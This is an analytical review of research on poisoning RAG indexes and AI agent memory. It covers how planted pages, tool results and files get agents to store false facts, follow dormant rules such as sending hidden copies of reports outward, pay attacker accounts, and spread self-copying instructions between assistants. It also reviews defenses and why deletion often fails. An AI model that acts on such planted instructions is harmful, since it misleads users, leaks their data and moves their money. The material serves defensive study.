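Questions can also be linked because they depend on the same fact. Graph-based RAG makes such links explicit. A language model reads the documents and extracts entities, such as a virus or a company, and the relations between them. The system stores these as a graph and follows its connections to answer questions.

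*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the computer worm Stuxnet. How to detect it and how to stop it both depend on which technique it uses, so an attacker who inserts a false relation naming a different technique can make both answers wrong. In the paper's attack, GragPoison, the attacker guesses which relations the target questions share and picks the ones that cover the most questions. For each, the attacker writes text claiming that a false relation has replaced the true one, much as in CorruptRAG. They then add invented entities connected to the entity that the false relation names, because the system gives priority to well-connected entities.

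Each false relation covered an average of 2.3 to 3.4 questions. When GPT-4o wrote the texts, the attack succeeded on 76 to 96% of questions across four datasets, which works out to 2.2 to 3.0 wrong answers per relation.

However, Liang and colleagues planted at least eight short texts for each relation: three versions of the main claim and further text for five supporting entities. That is an average of at most 0.4 wrong answers per text. The supporting entities were essential, since adding three of them raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points. But the texts for one relation total only about 270 to 430 tokens, which would fit on a single page. If the attack worked equally well from one page, that page would cause two or three wrong answers, but the study did not test this.

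The success rate may also include errors that the attack did not cause, because any incorrect answer counts as a success. The questions in these datasets require several reasoning steps, and the system might have answered some of them incorrectly even without an attack.

Graph-based systems resisted older attacks better than ordinary RAG did. PoisonedRAG, with five texts per question, succeeded on 70 to 97% of questions in ordinary RAG but on 57 to 68% in two graph-based systems. According to Liang and colleagues, the model that builds the graph often drops or corrects the false claim when genuine text appears alongside the claim, and a new entity with few connections ranks low.

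### Comparing the attacks per document

The table converts the main results into questions affected per planted text:

| Attack and retriever | Texts planted | Questions tested | Questions per text | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text for all questions, Contriever (2023) | 1 | 3,452 new | 2,907 | Retrieval, top 20 |
| The same, with a fixed slogan | 1 | 3,452 new | 404 | Retrieval, top 20 |
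| The same without a slogan, DPR (2025) | 1 | 3,452 new | 0 | Retrieval, top 20 |
| Texts for clusters of questions, Qwen3 (2026) | 50 | 3,452 new | 4 | Retrieval, top 20 |
| One image for all questions, CLIP-L | 1 | 20 new | 18–20 | Retrieval, first place |
| One image for all questions, ColPali or GME | 1 | 20 new | 0 | Retrieval, first place |
| UniC-RAG, average of four collections | 100 | 500 known | 4 | Changed answers |
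| UniC-RAG, HotpotQA | 100 | 2,000 known | At least 18 | Changed answers |
| GragPoison | At least 8 per relation | About 300 per dataset | At most 0.4 | Wrong answers |

The size of the test limits these counts. The image for CLIP-L was tested on only 20 new questions, so it could not have reached more. For attacks aimed at all questions, the share reached is a better guide to real use than the count. By share, the image did at least as well as the text that reached 2,907 questions.

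The figures for several texts are averages, so they are weak evidence of how many questions one text would reach alone. The 50 texts planted against Qwen3 together reached 180 questions, but a few might account for most of these. An average can also hide overlap, when two texts reach the same question and one of them adds nothing.

The largest numbers come from tests in which a weak retriever returned meaningless text, and those tests did not check whether the text changed an answer. An operator can avoid most of that risk by choosing a different retriever. Texts aimed at a few similar questions are harder to rule out, because they worked on retrievers that had resisted broader attacks. An attacker making a false claim about a fact that many users ask about may not need optimized text, because an ordinary page on that subject already matches their questions.

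## How a document enters agent memory and persists there

A document that matches only a few questions can still do lasting harm if an agent takes notes on it. In an example from *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a documentation page falsely presents an attacker's server as the official download site for a software package. An agent reads the page during a task and saves the claim as an installation note. Weeks later, a user asks for help with the same package, and the agent finds its note and recommends the attacker's server without rereading the page.

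The attack can fail at three points, so the chance that it affects a given later task is

chance of harm = chance of writing × chance of retrieval once written × chance of use once retrieved

Early studies assumed that the attacker could put memories directly into the agent's store. *AgentPoison* (2024), for example, optimized trigger words that made an agent retrieve memories planted this way. In most newer studies, the attacker controls only a page, file or message that the agent might read.

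### Four routes into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* distinguishes four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- The agent obeys a text that tells it to remember something.
- The agent follows a standing rule from its developer, such as to save useful information, and judges for itself what qualifies.
- The agent summarizes its recent history when its context window fills up or a session ends.
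- The agent turns a finished task into a skill, a set of steps that it can reuse.

Only the first route needs a command. A false but plausible network policy can enter memory under the standing rule because it looks useful. Repeating a claim helps it survive summarizing because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. A harmful step can become part of a skill if the task finishes without errors. Some agents revise their skills after each use and may then build later steps around the harmful one.

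The study tested these routes with MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases, on OpenClaw and another open-source agent, Hermes. It calls the share of cases in which the agent stored the attacker's instruction the "attack success rate", although a stored entry may never affect anything. It then measured how often a stored entry changed the agent's behavior on a related request in a new session:

| Attack | Stored, OpenClaw | Used once stored, OpenClaw | Stored, Hermes | Used once stored, Hermes |
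|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim that survives summarizing | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

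Multiplying the storage and use rates for each attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes stored poison about twice as often, partly because its rules for saving are looser and it summarizes after only 2,200 characters. It used stored poison almost four times as often. Hermes copies its memory, including any poisoned entries, into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw adds a stored entry to the model's context only if the agent searches its memory.

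Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software around the model. Other models might give different rates. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers put the hostile text directly in the prompt, labeled as external data, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

Filters for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four, caught 84% of those with a visible pattern, such as a command or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory attacks did not improve its overall detection rate.

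### What the agent's rewriting changes

Memory systems usually shorten or rephrase what they save, which can ruin a carefully worded attack. Zang and colleagues ran four earlier attacks on four open-source memory systems. Later searches found the attack text 93.1% of the time when they stored it unchanged, but 77.9% of the time after the memory systems had rewritten it. Wording that made the text easier to find also reduced how often the false claim survived the writing step, from 59.4% of cases to 47.3%.

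Their own attack, PipePoison, avoids this conflict by testing the text on private copies of agents and memory systems and revising it for whichever step fails, whether writing, retrieval or use. Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, each with a store that already held 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers. On average, the false claim survived the writing step in 76.1% of cases and changed the agent's behavior in 73.4%, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. Without poison, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases.

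The attacker in that test had practiced the attack on the same setup the victim used. When the victim used a different framework, memory system and models, the attack still succeeded in 58 to 64% of cases.

The attack succeeded less often when there was other content alongside the poison, either in what the agent read or in the memory it later searched. When the tool returned ten items instead of one, the success rate fell from 71–76% to 47–52%, because the poisoned item made up less of what the agent saved. Enlarging the store from 100 to 3,000 memories reduced success less, to 59–69%.

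Some memory systems rank newer entries above older ones, but this gave little protection. After 100 further sessions, the attack still succeeded in 57 to 66% of cases if the new sessions covered other subjects and in 49 to 59% if they covered the same one, compared with 67 to 73% without this defense. A poisoned memory about a topic the user rarely raises may therefore stay effective for a long time.

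None of the eight defenses in the study stopped the attack. The best, which looks for contradictory memories and reconciles them, lowered the attack's success rate to 41–48%. Labels that mark a memory as coming from an outside source helped less. The attacker did not know about any of these defenses, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### From a stored memory to an action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that save facts about their users. The researchers planted text in news articles, code, legal filings and other documents to try to make the assistant store an invented fact about the user. In 500 cases, the invented fact was a preference or belief, such as a liking for a certain brand. In 200, it concerned an action, such as always uploading exported files to a certain address.

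The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory. The last two columns show how often it then carried out the attacker's action, once the system had retrieved the memory:

| Model | Stored, preference or belief | Stored, action | Action taken, related task | Action taken, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
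| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |

The often-quoted range of 60 to 89% thus covers only tasks that were related to the planted memory and in which the system had already retrieved it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later steps separately from the writing step, so the 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes memories that this model would seldom have saved. Across the whole sequence, 3% to 66% of attacks led to the attacker's intended action on a related task, depending on the model, and at most 5% did on unrelated tasks.

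The system likewise retrieved a planted action memory far more often for related requests (94 to 98%) than for unrelated ones (13 to 18%). When the user asks for a file export, a false memory about exports looks like a genuine requirement, and the assistant can follow it while still completing the export. In a conversation about something else, the assistant is less likely to use the memory because it has little bearing on the request.

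High write rates depended on wording optimized over many attempts. A simpler attack, which hid the false fact in an invented user review, worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of the preference and belief cases. GPT-5.5's write rates also fell when a separate program decided what to save, from 99.8% to 75.0% for preferences and beliefs and from 91.5% to 46.5% for actions.

The researchers also took a sample of attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The commercial products therefore had the weakness, but these rates don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the sample excluded attacks that had failed.

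Stricter instructions in the system prompt helped some models far more than others. The best set of instructions cut GPT-5.5's write rate for preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2%, and an attacker who knew about the instructions raised it to only 15.2%. With Kimi K2.6, such an attacker raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

### Attempts by real companies

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries,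 including health, finance and, in one case, security. Free tools let any website add such a button.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many assistants stored the claim or later acted on it. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors reported in Copilot. The method also differs from planting a document because the hostile text arrives as the user's own request. An assistant has more reason to obey its user than to obey a web page, so these cases are weak evidence about how often documents poison memory in practice. They do show that ordinary businesses, not just criminals, have a motive to try.

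### Memories that do harm only together or later

A filter that checks each new memory by itself can miss poison that becomes harmful only in combination or in a certain situation. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built 1,227 cases of three kinds:

- A single false record, such as a wrong address for a company's production server.
- Several records that mislead together. One might mention a second server, another praise its speed, and another give its address.
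- A dormant record that takes effect in a certain situation, such as a rule to send a hidden copy of each month-end report to an outside address.

They ran the cases on ten models with three types of memory. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer, averaged over the models:

| Defense | Single record | Several records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
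| Check new memories for consistency | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a language model judge new memories | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Favor reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter out unusual memories | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Combination of methods | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check almost eliminated attacks with a single false record, but more than a quarter of dormant attacks still worked, because a record such as a rule about month-end reports contradicts nothing in memory when the agent saves it. Attacks that use several records work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces at once. Averaged over the defenses that check new memories, the pieces entered memory but the agent did not retrieve them all together in 38.6% of cases. Defenses at retrieval helped most against this kind of attack because they only had to remove one piece.

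The combined defense lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%, but it still let through about one dormant attack in seven.

Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the pieces in separate interactions. A single document might supply all of them, because some memory systems split a text into separate facts, but the researchers did not test this. In the server example, the record with the attacker's address is suspicious by itself, so a filter that checks addresses might catch it.

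### How many later tasks one observation affects

The studies above test one or a few later requests. Yang and colleagues instead followed agents through long sequences of tasks. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Each task is a separate session, and the agent carries over only what its memory system has saved.

In each run, the researchers add the attacker's text once to the result of a tool call, normally in the first session. The agent then works through its remaining tasks, and the attacker does nothing more. Depending on the type of task the text targets, the attacker wants the agent to send a certain email or Slack message, transfer $10 to a certain account, or recommend a certain hotel.

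Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. They measured persistence (retrieval of the original poisoned entries), propagation (retrieval of later copies) and reach (the agent carrying out the attacker's goal in a later session). For reach, they reported both the share of later tasks in which this happened and the share of runs in which it happened at least once.

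Task-level reach is the product of two rates:

share of later tasks affected = share that retrieve poison × share of those in which the agent acts on it

For A-MEM, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model and attack text that nobody had optimized, this gives

89.84% × 23.39% ≈ 21.02%

The 93 runs that stayed within one type of task had 802 sessions, of which 709 came after the first. A-MEM therefore retrieved poison in 637 later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 149. That is an average of 1.6 harmful tasks for each poisoned observation. The other systems varied widely:

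| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

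The retrieval rate covers all runs, including those in which the system never stored the poison, so it already accounts for failures to write.

Letta and Graphiti show why both measures of reach matter. The attack worked at least once in fewer runs with Letta than with Graphiti, but it affected twice as many tasks with Letta. The poison seldom influenced the agent using Letta, but when it did, the agent tended to follow it repeatedly.

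Yang and colleagues then had another model revise the attack text for each memory system, using practice tasks outside the benchmark. With A-MEM, the retrieval rate hardly changed, but the agent acted on the poisoned text it retrieved twice as often. The share of later tasks affected rose from 21.0% to 44.0%, or about 3.4 harmful tasks per poisoned observation. With Letta, the share tripled to 46.3%, while with Graphiti it rose only to 9.3%.

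Much of the harm came only after the first session. With Graphiti and the optimized text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 4.3% of runs during the first session and in 30.1% at least once afterward.

#### Copies within one agent's memory

An agent that follows a poisoned memory records having done so, and the next session can retrieve that later entry too. When A-MEM retrieved the unoptimized poison, it found only original entries 60% of the time, only later ones 8% of the time, and both 32% of the time. With the optimized text, the shares were 37%, 13% and 50%. Seeing the instruction twice may make it look like an established practice. Deleting the original entries would not remove the later ones.

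The benchmark may understate this copying. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so poison can spread only through the agent's words and actions and its tools' output. A system that saves everything in the model's context could make more copies.

### Distance, unrelated work and an existing history

Thirty-one of the sequences mix all four types of task and run for up to 60 sessions. In these sequences, which apparently used the optimized text, agents with A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora carried out the attacker's goal less often after 31 or more sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the fifth system, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout.

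The agents also acted on the poison much less often when the current task was of a different type from the one the attacker had in mind. The last two columns below combine all types of task. They compare agents that started with an empty memory and agents that had first stored about 50 harmless conversations:

| Memory system | Affected, intended type of task | Affected, other types | Affected overall, empty memory | Affected overall, after about 50 conversations |
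|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Agents avoided harm from poison meant for another type of task mainly because they rarely acted on it after retrieving it. A-MEM returned poison in 82% of tasks of the intended type and 66% of tasks of other types. When poison was retrieved, the agent acted on it in 27% of cases for the intended type and 5% for other types. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same pattern, but with a much larger drop in retrieval.

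The harmless history instead reduced retrieval by more than 30 points with A-MEM and Memora, because the poison had to compete with some 500 stored messages. Once retrieved, the poison was about as persuasive as before. In 45% of runs with Memora, the attack still worked at least once.

Without the history, poison was most durable in Letta. But with the history, Letta retrieved poison in only 7.9% of later tasks (about 206 of 2,596), and the agent never acted on it. What Letta already contains when the poison arrives seems to matter more than how many sessions follow. A separate test supports this. When the poison arrived halfway through a series of similar tasks instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% with Letta but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

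A new Letta assistant may therefore be much more vulnerable than one used for months. However, the attacker had practiced only on agents with empty memories, so the zero result is not proof of safety.

### Why memory designs differ

Most of the differences between the five systems come from how much of the original text each one saves and later returns.

A-MEM saves each session as a note and searches those notes directly, so a search can return much of the original wording. Memora extracts short facts but also keeps the full session, and its search can follow a link from a fact to the session. In one run, the system followed a harmless fact to a poisoned session that the direct search had missed.

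Graphiti also stores complete sessions, but it returns only short statements about how people, accounts and other things are related. In one banking run, it saved the attacker's text word for word, but none of the statements it returned contained the instruction. Mem0 saves only the facts that a language model extracts from a session, which explains why it stored the unoptimized poison in just 61% of runs.

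Letta keeps a small core memory that the agent sees in every session, whatever the task. Once poisoned text enters this core, the agent sees it without having to retrieve it through a search. This explains why the attack lasted a long time in new agents but failed in established ones, where the core presumably already held other material. Hermes has a similar weakness because it loads its memory at the start of each session.

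Gao and colleagues found a similar ranking among simpler memory systems. Stores that kept whole passages were the most vulnerable, followed by those that kept summaries and then those that split text into facts. Discarding the original wording could also make an agent forget useful information. After the 50 conversations, Yang and colleagues asked one question about each history. Agents with Graphiti answered 70% correctly, compared with 77% for A-MEM and 75% for Memora. With only 31 different questions, that gap is too small to establish a trade-off.

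The comparison is between whole products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single design choice. For example, A-MEM returned five notes, while Mem0 returned up to 20 facts. The results also depended on the model. With the same optimized text, the share of tasks affected in Memora was 29.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 48.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. In Letta, the share was higher with GPT-5.6 Luna (46.3%) than with GPT-5.4 mini (4.9%).

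### Spread into new files and other agents

A poisoned memory can also spread beyond the agent that stored it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that this gives the poison more places to act and can change how much authority it has, since the next agent may trust a note from another agent more than a web page. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), earlier experiments spread attacks through shared stores, email assistants and chats between agents.

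*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether one file could spread through assistants that have no direct contact. Each simulated worker had a private assistant, and the workers exchanged reports, code and other files. The planted text told an assistant to remember the attacker's message and pass it on in files that it wrote later. The researchers ran 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 workers, with one poisoned file in each:

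| Model | Assistants that stored the message | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 76% |

These figures depend on the attacker's server. The planted text also told each assistant to send its new files to that server, which put a fresh copy of the attack into them. Without the server, the assistants must reproduce the text from memory, and it loses detail at every step. Blocking uploads to unknown servers would stop this version of the attack.

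Assistants that read an infected file usually stored its message, at rates from 69% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Spread depended more on how often uninfected assistants came across such files, which made up 18 to 55% of their reads. A few popular files and assistants therefore caused most of the infections. In larger groups of 30 assistants, the most infectious fifth of the infected assistants caused 69% of all transmissions, and more than half of those infected didn't infect any others. One file kept infecting new readers over 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. An infected file could also reinfect an assistant whose memory had been cleared.

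In the larger groups, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, but each group started with three poisoned files, so this result does not measure what one file can do. The simulated workers also followed a fixed schedule and kept sharing files, whereas a real colleague might notice a strange passage and delete it. Developing the attack against Luna took 4,002 test jobs, many more than most attackers would want to pay for.

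Agents that share a memory can infect one another through it without exchanging files. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system can promote a poisoned note from one agent's private memory to a shared store, where other agents use it without having seen the source. In one of the paper's tests, a filter that checked memories only at retrieval protected the agents in 65.0% of cases. Also checking memories when they were written, promoted or reused by another agent raised this to 88.4%. The guard that made these additional checks learned from the correct answers to the test tasks, which a real system would not have, so its advantage in practice may be smaller.

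A simulation in *MEMSAD* (2026) suggests how fast poison could spread this way. It started with five poisoned entries and 20 agents, and assumed a 30% chance that retrieved poison would be stored again. Half of the agents had encountered poison by step 5, 90% by step 14 and all of them by step 30. These figures measure only exposure, and the speed depends on the assumed 30%.

There is little evidence from outside simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. The instructions arose while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, and the company saw no effect beyond the simulated tools.

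## What remains after deletion

Deleting a poisoned document keeps new readers from finding it but does not undo what systems have already made from it.

Suppose a planted page on a company wiki gives the wrong bank account for a supplier. The search system indexes the page in chunks. When an employee asks about the supplier, the system caches its answer for reuse. An agent reads the page while paying an invoice. Its memory system stores a record of the session, extracts the account number as a fact and turns the finished task into a skill for paying that supplier. The agent also puts the account number in a report on a shared drive. By the time someone notices the error, one payment has gone out.

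The table shows what four kinds of cleanup would reach in a typical system:

| What exists | Delete the page and update the index | Delete the agent's session record | Delete everything on record as derived from the page | Restore the agent's memory from a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and indexed chunks | Removed | Stays | Removed | Stays |
| Cached answer | Stays until it expires | Stays | Removed if on record | Stays |
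| Session record | Stays | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Extracted fact | Stays | Stays | Removed | Removed |
| Payment skill | Stays | Stays | Removed if on record | Removed if the backup covers skills |
| Report on the shared drive | Stays | Stays | Removed if on record | Stays |
| Payment | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

In *ConfusedPilot*, Copilot repeated a deleted file's figures for under a minute. That delay applies only to the cached answer in the first row, which eventually expires. There is no reason to expect the remaining copies to disappear by themselves.

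People may not know that these copies exist. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real assistants, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking. Deletion controls are also scattered. According to Ding and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately.

Some memory products do not let an outside program delete an individual record. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) proposed a common interface for agent memory and tested it with five storage systems. Requests to delete a particular record from one of them, Cognee, had no effect because Cognee does not expose the identifier that its delete function needs.

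### Records that are only marked as invalid

Some memory systems respond to a correction by marking the old record as invalid but keeping it, which helps with audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such a record still influences agents. Most of their nine scenarios paired a revoked company policy that allowed a harmful action with a newer policy that forbade it. The old policies were ordinary, not planted by an attacker, but an operator who corrects a poisoned memory would rely on the same mechanism.

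Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 with its filter for expired records switched off both returned the revoked record in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agent saw them lowered it to zero.

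Such a filter works only if the system has recorded the correction. When Shen and colleagues supplied the new policy as ordinary text, Mem0, Cognee and LangMem stored both policies but did not mark the old one as invalid in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four scenarios and Zep, which uses the same engine, in six. Zep doesn't show the mark to the application, which therefore cannot filter by it. Adding a correct statement to an agent's memory may thus do nothing to stop the agent from using the poisoned one.

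### Summaries and extracted facts

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether deleting an original message also removes what a summary kept from it. They hid random codes in users' chat histories, had the memory system delete them, and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. The agent could not have guessed these codes or learned them in training, so any code it revealed must have come from the memory system.

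The table shows how often a code was still recoverable with Gemma 3 12B:

| Deletion method | Memory holds full messages | Memory holds extracted key facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% |
| Delete the code from the original text only | 0% | 21% |
| Also rebuild the summary from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| Purge the code from every copy | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the code with a redaction marker in every copy | 0% | 0% |

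Once the system had extracted key facts, deleting the original text had no effect. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result, with 22% of the codes still recoverable. All three methods that changed the derived copy worked. Rebuilding a summary also keeps its other contents accurate, but it requires the original sessions, which an operator may have discarded.

The 21% probably understates the problem for poisoned documents. It is low because summarizing drops most random codes, but attackers can write poisoned text to survive summarizing. PipePoison's false claims survived in about three-quarters of cases.

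The deletion test was also small, with 50 chat histories, and counted a code as recovered only if the agent repeated it exactly. Such a test could miss a paraphrased false claim that still misleads an agent. Chen and colleagues did not test caches or look for traces in the embeddings.

### Learned skills

A skill can be harder than a summary to recognize as a copy, because it describes a procedure and may keep none of the original wording. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 65 poisoned records of past tasks to SkillX, a system that turns such records into reusable skills. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious but only 11.4% of the 264 skills SkillX produced from them.

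Harmless-looking names and descriptions explain part of the drop. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their content and 10.0% when also given their names and descriptions. An operator who searches the skill library for suspicious text would therefore miss most of the copies.

The paper's best-known figure is that 80.0% of attacks through skills persist after somebody deletes the poisoned records. It comes from a test with 25 tasks:

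| Condition | Tasks on which the attack took effect |
|---|---|
| Poisoned record placed directly in the model's context | 17 (68.0%) |
| Skills made from the records | 10 (40.0%) |
| The same skills after deletion of the records | 8 (32.0%) |

The 80.0% persistence rate is based on 8 of 10 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. SkillX stores its skills separately from the records, so deleting the records should not have affected the skills. The drop from ten to eight may be random variation in which skill the system chose, in which case the true persistence would be close to 100%. The attack worked less reliably through skills than through direct exposure, but deleting the source records did little to block it.

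The test shows that harmful skills remained available, but it doesn't show that they caused damage. Ying and colleagues counted a success when the system selected a skill that their detectors classified as harmful, and no agent carried one out. In a small supplementary check, a model given such skills wrote code with dangerous commands on three of four tasks. All the results come from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a separate test of skill selection, 305 of the 356 skills in the library were poisoned, far more than one document would probably produce. Harmful skills also came up on three of 15 unrelated, harmless tasks.

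### Clues that a search misses

After deleting a document, an operator might also search memory for similar content and delete that. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *MEMCUT* how much such a search can miss. Their benchmark is about forgetting private facts at a user's request, not about removing poison. It contains 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversation histories. Each secret is stated outright, but a reader could also work it out from about eight ordinary messages elsewhere in the history.

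In one case, the user's company has hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. Separate messages mention the contract, the firm's owner, her husband and his job, and the secret cannot be worked out from any one of them.

The researchers measured recovery in two ways. They asked the assistant about the secret and let it search its own memory. They also gave the same model all the surviving relevant memories directly, to see what the store still contained. The ranges below cover five memory designs and four models:

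| Cleanup | Secrets recoverable from the surviving memories |
|---|---|
| Delete the statement and everything derived from it | 85–99% |
| Also delete the ten closest matches to the user's request | 48–86% |
| Instead, let a language model choose ten of the 20 closest matches | 39–76% |

Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough to make the average secret unrecoverable. The main obstacle was the search, because the 20 closest matches contained only about half of the relevant messages. On a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all 20 matches still left 43 to 72% of the secrets recoverable. In the example of the hired firm, the relevant messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the user's request, because they shared names with it but little other wording.

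The assistant's answers made the cleanup look more successful than it was. In the simplest memory design, deleting the statement lowered the share of secrets the assistant revealed from 91–95% to 57–60%, but at least 96% of the secrets could still be recovered from what was left.

These percentages do not carry over to poisoned documents, because a true secret leaves traces all over a person's ordinary messages, while a false claim usually has no independent support. It can gain support if the attacker plants several records that mislead together, as in some *MemPoison* cases, or if the agent acts on the claim and stores the resulting receipts and confirmations. A search for text that resembles the original document could miss these records. Even if the assistant stops repeating the claim, an operator cannot conclude that the poison is gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* states that one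 working path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the poison could become active again.

### Cascading deletion

Instead of searching for copies afterward, a system can record what each copy came from when it makes it. Deleting a source can then trigger the deletion of everything derived from it. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that treats each kind of copy differently:

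- It revokes beliefs that depended on the deleted record.
- It quarantines summaries, user profiles, index entries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from the surviving sources.
- It marks reversible actions, such as a booking that the agent can cancel, for reversal and logs the others as permanent.

The cascade cannot follow a link that nobody recorded. Ding and colleagues point out that summarizing often destroys these links, because a sentence that combines ten sessions may not show which session each part came from. They cite a benchmark in which existing memory systems scored 3% on tests of whether a change to one memory reached the memories that depended on it.

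Deleting every linked copy can also remove too much. A statement may rest on both a poisoned memory and a reliable document, in which case it would still be justified without that memory. The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from memories already identified as faulty, traces what the agent derived from them and keeps anything that also has independent support. It then quarantines unsupported memories and reruns only the steps needed to correct the last answer.

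The test covered 150 cases of faulty memory in shopping, travel and customer support, including outdated and misattributed records as well as poison. The method corrected the failed answer in 85.3% of cases and kept all the harmless memories. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, corrected 77.3%. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases with the new method and 12.1% with the alternative.

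Two lenient rules may help explain the higher recurrence. The method keeps a plan if even one reliable source supports part of it. It also quarantines a derived memory only if that memory repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. A poisoned preference for a brand might contain no such detail and so stay active.

### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier version of memory, so the system must have kept one. *MoM* (2026) tested this with honest mistakes instead of attacks. In each of 140 cases, the system stored an object's location, received a wrong update, and later learned that the update was an error. It recovered the right location in every case when it kept earlier versions, and in none when it didn't. Graphiti kept the earlier location but also never recovered it, because it has no operation that makes an invalidated record valid again.

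Restoring an old backup also erases everything the agent has learned since. If an agent saves ten useful memories a day and the operator discovers the poison after 30 days, a simple rollback deletes 300 useful memories. A system can recover some of them by rerunning the later sessions without the poison.

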